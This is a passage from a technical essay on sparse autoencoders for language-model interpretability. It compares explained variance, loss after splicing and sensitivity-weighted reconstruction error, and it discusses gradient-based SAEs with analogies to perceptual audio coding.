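The Qwen SAE explains the most total variance of the five but has the second-largest loss increase, while the Gemma SAE explains the least variance and is level with the best on loss increase. The error in the other directions ranks these five better, but it is not a reliable guide across models either. The SAE for Pythia-70M, a very small model, left only 11.3 percent of the variance in those directions unexplained, the least of all nine SAEs, and still raised the loss by 0.176.

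Researchers still rely on explained variance. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it as the main measure of reconstruction quality for an SAE trained on image activations, and reports a score of 0.9978. The researchers chose it because squared error depends on the scale of the activations, which they had centred but not rescaled. Explained variance corrects for overall scale but not for an imbalance between directions. In DINOv2-base, another vision model, Delisle and Tan found that SAEs explained 98.7 percent of the variance but left 34.3 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The aircraft SAE could have a similar gap, depending on how the variance in that model is distributed.

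The problem described so far affects only the score. Dividing by the total variance makes the error in the other directions look small but does not reduce that error's weight in training, since a unit of squared error counts the same in any direction. Massive activations harm training in a different way. On tokens that have them, SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 latents on directions that partly overlapped with the dominant one, leaving little for anything else. In Qwen, these tokens were only about 2 percent of the total, but their squared error in the other directions was 18 times that of ordinary tokens.

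The SAEs also rebuilt the dominant direction differently in each training run. Suppose one latent points up and to the left and another points up and to the right. Equal amounts of the two add up to a vector pointing straight up, as would equal amounts of a pair tilted forwards and backwards. With TopK, squared error gives no reason to prefer one pair to another or to a single upright latent. Delisle and Tan ranked the latents in their GPT-2 SAEs by how much removing each one raised the loss. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random start, so a researcher studying those latents would mostly be studying chance results of training.

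### What normalization and removal can repair

None of these defects necessarily requires a loss that accounts for later layers. The simplest fix for the misleading score is to report the error outside the dominant direction separately.

Gao and colleagues normalized each activation by subtracting the mean of its coordinates and dividing by the resulting length, so that every token counted equally regardless of its activation's size. They did this partly because the network itself normalizes the residual stream before each layer. For one of their GPT-2 SAEs, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the overall unexplained share in the original units, but only 1.03 times after normalization. Their power law also comes from normalized activations, so it supports squared error after rescaling more than it supports squared error on raw activations with a dominant direction.

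Dividing all of a layer's activations by one number, as Lieberum and colleagues did, leaves explained variance unchanged, because the error and the variance change by the same factor. They also left out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, which can greatly reduce the dominant direction's share of the variance. In Gemma-2-2B, that share falls from 76.5 to 14.9 percent without the first position and the special tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position alone reduces it from 96.6 to 2.9 percent. In Qwen, it remains at 99.7 percent, because massive activations also occur elsewhere in the text.

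These remedies make the score more informative, but they do not necessarily produce a better SAE. Delisle and Tan compared several ways of preparing Qwen's activations for training, then converted the reconstructions back to the original units before measuring them. One method was whitening, which rescales the principal directions to have roughly the same variance. To remove the dominant direction, they subtracted each activation's component along it, trained the SAE on the remainder, and added the exact component back before splicing.

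| Preparation of Qwen's activations | Unexplained, other directions | Loss after splicing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 2.505 |
| Normalizing each activation | 47.4% | 2.656 |
| Leaving very long activations out of training | over 25,000% | 2.866 |
| Whitening | 19.6% | 2.465 |
| Removing the dominant direction | 20.2% | 2.465 |

Normalization made the SAE worse on both measures. An SAE trained without the activations with the largest norms failed badly on those activations, so anyone who trains this way should leave those tokens untouched when splicing. For Qwen, the filtered SAE did worse than the standard one even on ordinary tokens.

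Removing the dominant direction worked about as well as whitening. The SAE in the table had 63 latents plus one number for the removed component, so the improvement did not come from a longer description. In a separate test with 64 latents plus that number, removal cut Qwen's loss increase from 0.115 to 0.065. Removal also eliminated most of the instability between runs. In GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared in another run rose from 5.5 to 73 percent.

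Qwen is an extreme case. In the other eight models, removal reduced the loss increase by 0.6 to 10.6 percent. For GPT-2, the reduction was 8.3 percent in one test but disappeared in another that used less text and more training runs. Whitening did slightly worse than the standard method in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B. It also can't be defended as preserving the network's own coordinates, because it magnifies directions in which activations vary little, whether or not the network uses them.

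An even simpler way to fix the instability is to add a penalty on the strengths of the latents, similar to the L1 penalty in older SAEs. This favours latents that point straight along the dominant direction, because tilted ones need larger strengths to cover the same distance. In GPT-2, such a penalty raised the proportion of important latents that reappeared from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, while changing sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1 percent.

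Rescaling and removal cannot establish how much each direction matters, because they start from its variance. Delisle and Tan tested this by replacing the component along a chosen direction with its average value and running the rest of the network. In Qwen, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 when they replaced the component along the dominant direction, but did not rise when they did the same for the direction with the second-largest variance. In GPT-2, replacing the component along the direction with the second-largest variance raised the loss from 3.93 to 4.22.

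The dominant direction, though essential to the network's predictions, was useless to linear classifiers. Classifiers trained on Qwen's full activations averaged 86.2 percent accuracy across four tasks, including sentiment and news topics. Without the dominant direction, they averaged 86.3 percent. Although the direction accounted for almost 99.9 percent of the variance, the activations alone could not have shown whether the network or the classifiers needed it.

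## The case for weighting error by its effect on the output

Delisle and Tan had to run the later layers to find out which directions a network uses, because variance does not show this. Supporters of sensitivity weighting want the error measure to include that information, because they think an error matters to the extent that it changes what the network goes on to do.

### Why the length of an error can mislead

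One argument for this view is that the length of an error depends on the choice of coordinates, which can change without affecting the network's behaviour. Suppose someone doubles the second coordinate of every activation at some layer and halves the weights that read it. The predictions stay exactly the same, but any squared error in that coordinate is now four times as large. Picozzi (2026) shows in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* that any invertible linear change of the activations leaves the network's behaviour unchanged if the later layers compensate for it. Squared error can therefore rank two reconstructions in opposite orders in two networks that always make the same predictions, while output KL ranks them the same way in both.

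Training produced one particular set of coordinates, and the network's normalization steps measure length in them. This supports squared error to the extent that it is a reason to think the coordinates carry some information, but it does not show that errors of equal length in those coordinates matter equally.

Output KL is a better starting point for the weights than loss increase, because it compares the changed predictions with the network's original ones. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare a modified network's outputs with those of the original network, since two networks can reach the same average loss by computing different functions. They also point out that removing parts of a network can sometimes improve its loss. An SAE that left out such a part would score well on loss increase while misdescribing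 the network, but output KL would count the omission as an error.

### From output KL to a matrix of weights

The network's last step computes a logit, or score, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities p by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If an error changes the logit of token i by dᵢ, the output KL is exactly

KL = ln(Σ pᵢ exp(dᵢ)) − Σ pᵢdᵢ

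When every logit rises by the same amount, the two terms cancel and the KL is zero, because softmax ignores a shift that all tokens share. For small changes, expanding the exponential and the logarithm to second order gives

KL ≈ ½ [Σ pᵢdᵢ² − (Σ pᵢdᵢ)²]

The bracket is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its original probability. An error therefore does harm when it moves the logits of likely tokens relative to one another. In matrix form, the bracket is d′Fd, where F = diag(p) − pp′, diag(p) is a matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the prime marks a transpose.

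The Jacobian J connects the logits to the activation. It has a row for each logit and a column for each coordinate of the activation, and each entry is the rate at which that logit changes with that coordinate. A small error e in the activation changes the logits by about Je, so

KL ≈ ½ e′Ge, where G = J′FJ

G is the sensitivity matrix. Its diagonal entries weight the error in each coordinate, and its off-diagonal entries describe how errors in two coordinates reinforce or cancel each other. Replacing G with the identity matrix gives plain squared error.

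Treating many nonlinear layers as linear doesn't change the result at second order, as Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Jacobian Scopes*. The KL is at its minimum when the error is zero, so its slope there is zero. The layers' curvature adds terms to d that are quadratic in e, and these therefore affect the KL only at third order and above. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) derives the same F for changes that fine-tuning makes to the final activation, where J is the matrix that turns the activation into logits.

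Picozzi checked the formula on 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, slightly perturbing an activation for each of 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt. The ratio of measured to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. This supports the formula only for small changes. As *GIF* (2026) notes, the expansion does not limit how wrong the estimate can be for an error of a given size, and SAE errors are often large.

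The same matrix is useful in activation steering, where researchers change a network's behaviour by editing its activations. *FishBack* (2026) uses it to choose edits, measuring each edit by how much it changes the network's predictions, in KL divergence, rather than by its length.

### Two directions with very different weights

Take a network with two possible outputs, whose prediction depends on a single logit:

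logit = 3a₁ + 0.1a₂

Here a₁ and a₂ are the coordinates of the activation, and p is the probability of the first output. F reduces to the number p(1 − p), so the weight on a₁ is 9p(1 − p) and the weight on a₂ is 0.01p(1 − p).

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on a₁ | 2.25 | 0.089 |
| Weight on a₂ | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| Cost of an error of 0.1 in a₁ | 0.011 nats | 0.00045 nats |
| Cost of an error of 1 in a₂ | 0.001 nats | 0.00005 nats |

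The error in a₂ is ten times as long as the error in a₁, so the squared error is 100 times as large, but it does only a ninth as much harm to the output.

Both weights fall about 25-fold when the network becomes confident. An error of 0.1 in a₁ moves the logit by 0.3. When p is 0.5, this moves the probability to about 0.57 or 0.43, but when p is 0.99, the probability stays between 0.986 and 0.993. More activation error is therefore acceptable when the prediction is confident.

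Errors can also cancel. An error of 0.1 in a₁ together with −3 in a₂ leaves the logit, and therefore the output, unchanged, although the squared error is 9.01. A method that weighted each coordinate separately and ignored their interaction would estimate the effect on the output as 0.0225 nats when p is 0.5.

### Estimating the weights from gradients

J has tens of thousands of rows for a typical vocabulary, so computing it in full for every token is slow. A researcher can instead estimate G by running the network on some text, drawing a next token y at random from the network's predicted distribution, and computing g, the gradient of ln p(y) with respect to the activation. The average of the outer product gg′ over many draws approaches G. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) states this identity for the final hidden state. It holds because the gradient of ln p(y)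 with respect to the logits is a vector with 1 for the drawn token and 0 for the others, minus p. The average outer product of this vector with itself is F. Multiplying the vector by J′ gives g, so the average of gg′ is J′FJ, which equals G.

Training does not even require the matrix. For an error e,

e′(gg′)e = (g·e)²

so a single dot product with a sampled gradient gives an unbiased, though noisy, estimate of the weighted error. The noise is worst for confident predictions. In the two-output network with p = 0.99, the likely output comes up in 99 draws out of 100, and the squared gradient with respect to the logit is then only 0.0001. In the remaining draw it is 0.98. The average is 0.0099, as it should be, but about 99 percent of it comes from one draw in a hundred.

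Computing the average with the token that actually comes next in the text gives the empirical Fisher, which equals G only if the network's probabilities are correct for the text. It is convenient because training code already computes the gradient it needs. But if the network gives an output a probability of 0.99 and it occurs only 90 percent of the time, the average is 0.098 instead of 0.0099, about ten times too large. The extra weight comes from the network's mistakes, not from greater sensitivity in the prediction. *Limitations of the empirical Fisher approximation for natural gradient descent* (Kunstner, Hennig and Balles, 2019) shows that the empirical Fisher does not generally capture second-order information, and argues that the conditions under which it approaches the true Fisher are unlikely to hold in practice. The paper studies training a network's parameters, but the same algebra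 applies to activations.

When g is computed for the true token, g·e is also the first-order change in that token's log-probability. Squaring g·e penalizes an error that would improve the network's loss as heavily as one that would worsen it by the same amount.

The shortcut may still be useful as a low-compute diagnostic. A blog post by mongoobi (2026), *Transport Geometry as a Testable Hypothesis?*, proposes averaging (g·e)² using true-token gradients and calls the result sensitivity-weighted distortion. A comparison of SAEs with eight active latents, each trained on 100 million tokens, motivated the proposal. The SAE for Pythia-410M beat the one for Pythia-70M by 0.096 on explained variance but by only 0.009 on a measure based on the network's loss. The post describes a test of whether the new measure tracks the loss better than explained variance does, but the test was still running when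 the post was published.

### One matrix for each token or one for all

G depends on the token, since both J and p do. Using a separate G for each token gives the most accurate weights, and sampled gradients make this practical in training. Another option is to average G over a large body of text and use the same matrix for every token. The averaged matrix is less noisy and easy to store, with about a million entries for Pythia-410M.

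Averaging the weights across tokens loses information about where errors fall. If half the tokens in the two-output network have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.99, the average of p(1 − p) is 0.13, which is about half the correct value for the uncertain tokens and 13 times the correct value for the confident ones. Training an SAE with averaged weights would overweight errors on tokens where they hardly matter.

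In this network, a single number for each token would fix the problem, because confidence changes both weights by the same factor. A natural choice is the trace of G, the sum of its diagonal entries. Liu and colleagues show that the trace is proportional to the average effect on the output of a small error in a random direction. In a real network, the relative weights of directions can also change from text to text, and a single number per token cannot correct for that.

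Picozzi's steering experiments suggest that averaged weights can be useful, but that the choice of text to average over matters. Picozzi computed a single change to the activations from four "donor" prompts, using G averaged over four reference prompts to limit side effects. Across four models, this change disturbed the predictions on continuations of the reference prompts about three to six times less than a version based on plain length, and at least two times less than a version with G averaged over the donor prompts. The continuations came from the same prompts as the weights, so the experiment does not show how well the weights carry over to other text.

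### Fixed weights as a change of coordinates

A fixed G makes weighted error the same thing as plain squared error in different coordinates. Choose a matrix A for which A′A = G. Then

e′Ge = ‖Ae‖² = ‖Ax − Ax̂‖²

A researcher can multiply every activation by A, train an ordinary SAE on the results, and multiply the reconstructions by the inverse of A to return to the original units. In the two-output network with p = 0.5, and leaving out the interaction between coordinates, A multiplies a₁ by 1.5 and a₂ by 0.05. The whitening that Delisle and Tan tested is the same kind of operation, but its matrix comes from the variance of the activations and ignores the later layers.

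Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, show how much changing the error weighting can alter an SAE. They worked with an image generator that refines a picture over many steps, and trained the SAE after subtracting from each activation the part that a linear model could predict from the previous step. They proved that this is equivalent to training on the original activations with a different weighting of the error. Compared with an ordinary SAE of equal sparsity, theirs explained more of the variance in the unpredictable part (31 percent against 18 percent) but less of the variance in the original activations (47 percent against 58 percent). This confirms that reweighting the error makes an SAE more accurate where the weights are high and less accurate where they are low. The experiment did not test weighting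 by output sensitivity, because its weights came from predictability between steps.

The change of coordinates also shows which directions an SAE can afford to drop. If an SAE replaces the component along some direction with its average, the expected squared error is the variance along that direction. The expected cost is therefore

½ × variance × weight

Suppose a₁ has a variance of 0.04 and a₂ has a variance of 100, with the weights fixed at their values for p = 0.5. Dropping a₁ gives an error of 0.045 nats and dropping a₂ gives 0.125, although the weight on a₁ is 900 times the weight on a₂. Ranking by variance alone or by sensitivity alone can give the wrong order. The principal components of the transformed activations Ax take both into account.

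Picozzi tested a closely related prediction in Pythia-410M by setting one SAE latent at a time to zero, 303 times. The estimated effect, which combines the size of the change with G, had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the exact KL. Activation strength alone had a correlation of 0.896, so the weights improved on a measure that was already fairly good. Removing one latent is also a simpler change than the error of a whole reconstruction, which mixes many small inaccuracies.

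### Directions with no weight

Some directions have zero weight. In the two-output network, for example, moving a₁ by 1 and a₂ by −30 together never changes the logit. More generally, Bushnaq and colleagues note that the gradients later layers pass back to a layer may not span that layer's whole activation space. A change at right angles to all of these gradients then has no first-order effect on the output.

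Estimating the matrix from sampled gradients accidentally leaves more directions without weight. Each gradient gives weight to only one direction, so a matrix built from 500 gradients gives no weight to at least 524 of the 1,024 dimensions of a Pythia-410M activation. An SAE trained on that matrix could make very large errors in those dimensions without increasing its training loss. Such errors would take the activation outside the region where the approximation holds, and they might strongly affect the later layers.

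The usual protection is to add a small uniform weight α in every direction:

e′(G + αI)e = e′Ge + α‖e‖²

With α = 0.001, the measure assigns 0.0045 nats instead of zero to the cancelling error of 0.1 in a₁ and −3 in a₂. If α is too small, the extra term offers little protection, and if it is too large, the measure becomes plain squared error again. The extra term also brings back some dependence on coordinates. Picozzi found that steering directions stayed the same under changes of coordinates when the extra term changed with them, but shifted substantially when it was reset to the identity matrix.

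### Effects on later tokens

An activation affects the prediction at its own token and, through attention, the predictions at later tokens. Its full sensitivity matrix adds up all of these effects. If J(t, s) is the Jacobian from the activation at token t to the logits at token s, then

G(t) = Σ J(t, s)′ F(s) J(t, s), summed over s from t onwards

Liu and colleagues used Jacobians of a later prediction with respect to the input at each position to find which earlier words had influenced that prediction. In one example, LLaMA-3.2 predicted that a person was "liberal", and they traced this mainly to the word "Columbia" earlier in the text. A reconstruction error at "Columbia" could therefore harm a prediction several tokens later, and a measure based only on the next token would miss this.

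The sampling method also works across multiple positions. A researcher draws one token from the prediction at every position, adds up their log-probabilities and computes the gradient of the total. Because the draws are independent and the average gradient at each position is zero, the cross-terms between positions average to zero, leaving the sum above.

Splicing also changes the activations at all tokens at once. Attention can combine small errors from several tokens into a larger one, or cancel them. Using a separate G(t) for each token ignores these interactions, while summing g·e across tokens before squaring includes them.

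### Where coding theory puts the error

Engineers worked out the theory of sensitivity weighting for speech coders in the 1990s. These coders transmit a few parameters that describe the spectrum of a voice, and an error in the parameters matters to the extent that it distorts the spectrum. Gardner and Rao (1995), in *Theoretical analysis of the high-rate vector quantization of LPC parameters*, showed that for many coders with plenty of bits, the distortion approaches a quadratic form like e′Ge, and they named the matrix of weights the "sensitivity matrix". When the parameters are line spectral frequencies, this matrix is diagonal, so the coder can weight each parameter separately. In a neural network, rotating the coordinates can make one token's matrix diagonal, but the same rotation will not generally work for every token.

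Li, Chaddha and Gray (1999) made part of this analysis more rigorous in *Asymptotic Performance of Vector Quantizers with a Perceptual Distortion Measure*. They derived limits on how well coders can perform when the weights depend on the input, as in many perceptual measures.

The reasoning behind the audio coder's bit allocation also shows how best to distribute the error across coordinates. Each additional bit helps most where the weighted error is largest, so at the optimum the weighted errors are equal, and the raw squared error in each coordinate is inversely proportional to its weight.

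Linder, Zamir and Zeger (1999), in *High-Resolution Source Coding for Non-Difference Distortion Measures*, proved a general version for matrices that vary with the input. At the optimum, the weighted error has the same average size in every direction and for every input. Linder and Zamir's (1999) companion paper, which has the same main title, describes the ideal error as white noise multiplied by the inverse of the weighting. Johnston's music coder followed the same rule when it had too few bits.

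In the two-output network, the weights on a₁ and a₂ differ by a factor of 900. If we ignore their interaction, the ideal squared error in a₂ is 900 times that in a₁, so a typical error is 30 times as large. Splitting the squared error equally would give about 15 times the weighted error for the same number of bits. The ideal squared error would also be larger on confident tokens, by a factor of 25 at p = 0.99 compared with p = 0.5.

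Using the wrong weights can be worse than using no weights. If a researcher swapped the two weights and gave a₁ 900 times the squared error of a₂, the output error would be about 30 times that of an equal split. Linder, Zamir and Zeger derived a formula for the number of bits a coder wastes when it is optimized for one distortion measure and judged by another.

The theory also shows why weights that vary from token to token are harder to use than fixed ones. When G is fixed, multiplying by A turns the problem into plain squared error. When G varies, the same simplification requires a nonlinear change of coordinates that stretches space by the right amount at every point. Linder and colleagues found that such a change exists only if a system of differential equations has a solution, which it may not.

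These results assume that errors are small, that every direction has nonzero weight and that the coder is limited by the number of bits it uses. An SAE is limited by its number of active latents instead, and its errors are often large. With few latents available, it has to drop many directions almost entirely. Variance times weight is then a better guide to where to allow error than the inverse of the weight. The inverse rule becomes more relevant as the reconstruction improves.

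### The audio coder and the network compared

Coder designers replaced the human listener with a machine at least as early as 1995, when Oehler and Gray (1995), in *Combining Image Compression and Classification Using Vector Quantization*, added the expected loss from classification mistakes to the error measure of an image coder. In sensitivity weighting, the later layers of a language model take the listener's place. Niesen, Shah and Wornell (2007) describe the typical perceptual measure for images as applying a front end and a linear transform to both the original and the reconstruction, then pooling the differences. With a fixed G, sensitivity weighting has a similar structure: multiplying by A is the linear transform, and taking the squared length pools the error.

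| Perceptual audio coder | SAE with sensitivity-weighted error |
|---|---|
| Frame of sound | Activation at one token |
| Human ear | Later layers of the network |
| Critical bands | Directions in activation space, which vary by token |
| Loud sound raises the masking threshold | Confident prediction lowers the weights |
| Masking threshold | No tested equivalent |
| Noise-to-mask ratio | Weighted error e′Ge |
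| Bits | Active latents |
| Blind listening test | Splicing and output KL |
| Sound to play | Description to study |

The comparison with audio coding is weakest in that a network has nothing like the ear's fixed critical bands, which designers can build into a coder. The directions that matter in a network depend on the layer and the token, and researchers have to estimate them again for each new model.

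The masking threshold has no tested counterpart either. The measure e′Ge is positive for every error outside the zero-weight directions, however small, and the weights do not provide an obvious cutoff. Picozzi found that, at the networks' final layer, the strength of the sensitive directions falls gradually, roughly in inverse proportion to their rank, at least from the 2nd to the 80th, so the 10th direction is about five times as strong as the 50th. A researcher could declare 0.01 nats negligible, but that would be a choice about how much change to accept.

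Mistakes in the error weights are much easier to find than mistakes in an audio coder's masking model. Nobody can run a listener's ear inside a coder, but a researcher can splice a reconstruction into the network, run the later layers, and measure the effect on the output for any text.

The purposes also differ, since researchers train an SAE to study its latents. Supporters of sensitivity weighting can answer that the aim is to understand what the network computes, and that anything later layers ignore plays no part in that computation. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly argue that a description is likely to be easier to interpret if it omits differences that do not affect the network's function. They give some evidence that the parts of such a description interact more sparsely.

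Even if that is right, the weighting affects only which errors an SAE makes. Two dictionaries that produce the same reconstructions have the same weighted error, even when a person can understand the latents of only one of them.

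## Methods that use the network's gradients

Engineers used quadratic forms like e′Ge to compress networks long before interpretability researchers became interested in such forms. *Optimal Brain Damage* (LeCun, Denker and Solla, 1990) estimates that deleting a weight w raises the training error by ½hw², where h is the second derivative of the error with respect to w. By this estimate, deleting a weight of 2 with an h of 0.01 raises the error by 0.02, while deleting a weight of 0.5 with an h of 1 raises it by 0.125, so the larger weight should be deleted first. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a 2019 method by Wang and colleagues that prunes whole directions with small second derivatives instead of single weights. *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization* (Hsu and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to a method that replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two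 smaller ones. The usual version minimizes plain squared error, but this one counts errors more heavily in rows with high Fisher information.

A network's weights stay fixed after training, so engineers can estimate just once how much deleting each weight would increase the network's loss. Activations change with every token, so a method that applies the same idea to SAEs needs either a new gradient for each token or an average over many tokens.

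### Choosing latents by their effect

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, took the first approach. Their gradient SAE (g-SAE) is a TopK SAE with a different rule for choosing latents. Instead of the k largest strengths z, it keeps the k latents with the highest scores:

scoreᵢ = zᵢ + β zᵢ |dᵢ·g|

Here dᵢ is the dictionary direction of latent i, g is the gradient of the network's next-token loss with respect to the activation, and β sets how much the gradient counts. The product zᵢ|dᵢ·g| estimates how much the loss would change if the SAE dropped latent i. The score affects only which latents are selected. Each selected latent keeps its original strength in the reconstruction, and the training loss is still squared error.

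Suppose an activation consists of 2 units along latent A's direction and 1 unit along latent B's perpendicular direction, and the SAE can keep only one latent. The loss changes by 0.5 × 10⁻⁵ for each unit along A and by 4 × 10⁻⁵ for each unit along B. With β = 10⁵, the value Olmo and colleagues used, A scores 2 + 1 = 3 and B scores 1 + 4 = 5. A TopK SAE keeps A, which leaves a squared error of 1. The g-SAE keeps B, which leaves a squared error of 4 but cuts the estimated change in loss from 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁵.

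Slopes of this size are realistic. Olmo and colleagues measured average slopes of 2.1 to 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ in samples of g-SAE latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 small. With β = 10⁵, the gradient term therefore typically counts two to three times as much as the latent's strength.

The gradient term is closely related to sensitivity-weighted error. If the SAE drops latent i, the error e is zᵢdᵢ, and the square of the gradient term is (g·e)². This is the one-sample estimate of e′Ge, but computed with the true next token. The g-SAE therefore shares the weaknesses of the empirical Fisher, such as giving extra weight to tokens that the network predicted badly.

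The SAE's training loss contains no gradients of the network, but the selection rule still changes what the SAE learns. On each token, training updates the encoder only for the selected latents, and the decoder reconstructs the activation from their directions. Over many tokens, this biases the dictionary towards directions with a large effect on the network's loss. Setting β too high worsened both the reconstruction and the increase in the network's loss, so the strength term is needed too.

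Researchers compute the gradient at the original activation, so they never have to run the later layers on a reconstruction, unlike in end-to-end SAE training. The gradient also doesn't depend on the SAE, so they could compute it once for each token and store it with the activation, which would double the disk space needed.

A g-SAE requires this gradient at inference as well as in training, and the gradient depends on the text that follows. Two texts with the same activation but different continuations could therefore get different latents. This is awkward for a tool meant to describe what the network has computed so far, because the activation itself does not depend on the next token.

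### How well gradients predict a change in loss

Olmo and colleagues based their design on two measurements in GPT-2. They first computed how steeply the loss changes along random directions and along the difference between two real activations. If activations are sums of feature directions, the difference between two activations is also a combination of feature directions. From layer 3 onwards, the loss was significantly steeper along these differences than along random directions, even random directions that matched the activations' covariance. Olmo and colleagues conclude that the network's output is particularly sensitive to changes along the directions an SAE is supposed to find.

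Olmo and colleagues added random perturbations of various lengths to activations and measured the change in loss. The length of a perturbation correlated only weakly with its effect on the loss, which varied by as much as three orders of magnitude depending on the direction. The first-order estimate |g·e| generally correlated more strongly with the effect, especially in later layers and for smaller perturbations. They argue that SAE errors are generally at the smaller end of the range they tested, where gradients work best.

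Even a linear function would produce a range of three orders of magnitude, because the effect of a small random perturbation depends on how closely it aligns with the gradient, and most random directions are nearly at right angles to it. Among 400 random perturbations of equal length, the most harmful would typically have about 1,000 times the effect of the least harmful. The result confirms that length is a poor guide to the harm done by a random error, but SAE errors are not random, so it does not show that SAE errors of equal length differ as much.

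Other experiments support the narrower claim that gradients can identify which latents matter. In Picozzi's latent-removal test, the size of a similar gradient-based estimate correlated at 0.987 with the size of the measured effect. In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked the latents of an existing SAE for Gemma 2 9B by strength times gradient, using questions that the model had answered correctly. Zeroing the top ten latents cut exact matches with the correct answer from 100 to 51 percent, while zeroing the top ten by strength alone cut them only to 92 percent.

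Despite its name, Shu and colleagues' GradSAE does not train a new kind of SAE. It ranks latents using the gradient of the same answer it then tests, so the ranking should do well on that answer. The experiment shows that strong latents are not always influential, and the g-SAE's selection rule assumes this.

### Results on GPT-2

Olmo and colleagues ran most of their experiments on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with SAEs trained on about 14 million tokens. At equal sparsity, g-SAEs and TopK SAEs had similar reconstruction errors, but the g-SAEs raised the network's loss slightly less. This advantage was clearest when more latents were active per token, and it grew with dictionary size. It appeared at a layer about three quarters of the way through every size of GPT-2 they tested.

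The test may favour the g-SAE because it measures the loss on the true next token, and the g-SAE uses the gradient of that loss to select latents. Both the test and the selection rule give less weight to latents that matter for other plausible tokens. The KL divergence between the model's output distributions with and without the SAE would be a fairer measure.

The short training is another reason for caution, because a slight advantage at 14 million tokens could shrink or grow in a fully trained SAE. When mongoobi trained SAEs for two Pythia models on 10 million tokens, explained variance was better for the larger model's SAE, but the loss after splicing was better for the smaller model's. This disagreement disappeared with longer training.

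Many latents in an SAE go dead, meaning they stop activating. In the table, a latent counts as dead if it did not activate for five batches in a row. The last row gives the share of tokens on which the median latent was active, at an L0 of 32.

| | g-SAE | TopK | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead latents, L0 of 10 | 71% | 81% | 68% |
| Dead latents, L0 of 32 | 34% | 43% | 29% |
| Dead latents, L0 of 64 | 19% | 26% | 16% |
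| Activity of the median latent | 0.24% | 0.43% | 1.10% |

Olmo and colleagues write that g-SAEs have fewer dead latents than other architectures, but their figures support this only in comparison with TopK SAEs. The end-to-end SAEs had fewer dead latents than g-SAEs at all three sparsity levels.

The median g-SAE latent is active on fewer tokens than the median latent in the other SAEs, so it is more specific. But g-SAEs also have more latents that are active on over 10 percent of tokens, and latents that common are less likely to have a clear meaning.

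The largest improvement was in steering. For each latent, Olmo and colleagues found the vocabulary tokens that its direction promotes most, then added a multiple of that direction to the activation and measured how much more likely those tokens became. On average, the increase was more than five times as large for g-SAE latents as for TopK latents, and other tokens gained less probability.

An SAE that selects for influence might learn latents with unnaturally strong effects. Olmo and colleagues checked this with 1,000 latents from each SAE. The most influential g-SAE and TopK latents had similarly strong effects, and the g-SAE's average was higher because fewer of its latents failed to affect their tokens. This is good evidence that the g-SAE's latents don't have exaggerated effects. But the test favours latents that act directly on the vocabulary, so a latent that works mainly by changing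 what later layers compute could be important and still score poorly.

Latents in g-SAEs also tend to be closer in direction to their nearest neighbours than latents in other SAEs. In a sample of g-SAE latents, the loss was 38 percent steeper along the most crowded directions than along the most isolated ones, compared with 8 percent in the TopK SAE. More of the g-SAE's dictionary seems to lie along directions to which the network is sensitive. Olmo and colleagues could not tell whether these latents capture finer distinctions or nearly duplicate one another.

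Three people then judged whether 384 latents had a single meaning, without knowing which SAE each came from. They rated g-SAE and TopK latents about equally interpretable, and end-to-end latents slightly less so. With 128 latents of each type, a true difference of ten percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed, so the result rules out only a large loss of interpretability.

### Why the gradients stay out of the loss

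A more direct way to use gradients would be to train an SAE on (g·e)² or another sensitivity-weighted error. Olmo and colleagues say they kept gradients out of the loss because including them "tends to be unstable and expensive". They do not report which losses they tried or how the SAEs failed.

The instability is plausible because a single gradient gives no weight to almost every direction and is a very noisy estimate of sensitivity when the network is confident. Adding the same small weight to every direction might help, but Olmo and colleagues do not mention testing this.

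The amount of compute required is harder to explain, because computing (g·e)² takes one dot product once g is known, and the g-SAE already needs g for its selection rule. It would take more compute if the researchers recomputed the gradient at each reconstruction or took gradients of gradients. They found no significant increase in the compute needed to train the g-SAE itself, compared with TopK, on the GPT-2 models.

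A g-SAE uses the gradient to help select its latents, but it still learns to fit the activation equally well in every direction.

Olmo and colleagues also note that any method that uses gradients at the original activation may underestimate the harm done by larger errors. Networks may be robust to small changes around real activations, so the loss could be nearly flat there and rise steeply further away. The researchers suggest that higher derivatives might help, but know of no efficient way to use them.

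### Removing directions that do no work

Bushnaq and colleagues use gradients to build an interaction basis, a new set of coordinates for a layer that leaves out directions in which the activations do not vary or that do not affect the output. Unlike an SAE, this basis has at most as many directions as the original activation, and it does not limit how many are active on each token.

The method combines two matrices, both averaged over a body of text. The first measures how much the activations vary in each direction. The second is the average of J′J, which measures how strongly each direction affects the outputs. This is the averaged sensitivity matrix without F. F weights the logits by their probabilities, so without it every output counts equally.

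The method first rotates the activations to their principal directions, drops the directions with almost no variance, and rescales the rest to a variance of one. In these new coordinates, the second matrix measures how much a typical variation in each direction changes the output. The method then rotates again, to the principal directions of that matrix, and drops those with no effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tested a version with a final step that stretches each remaining direction in proportion to its effect.

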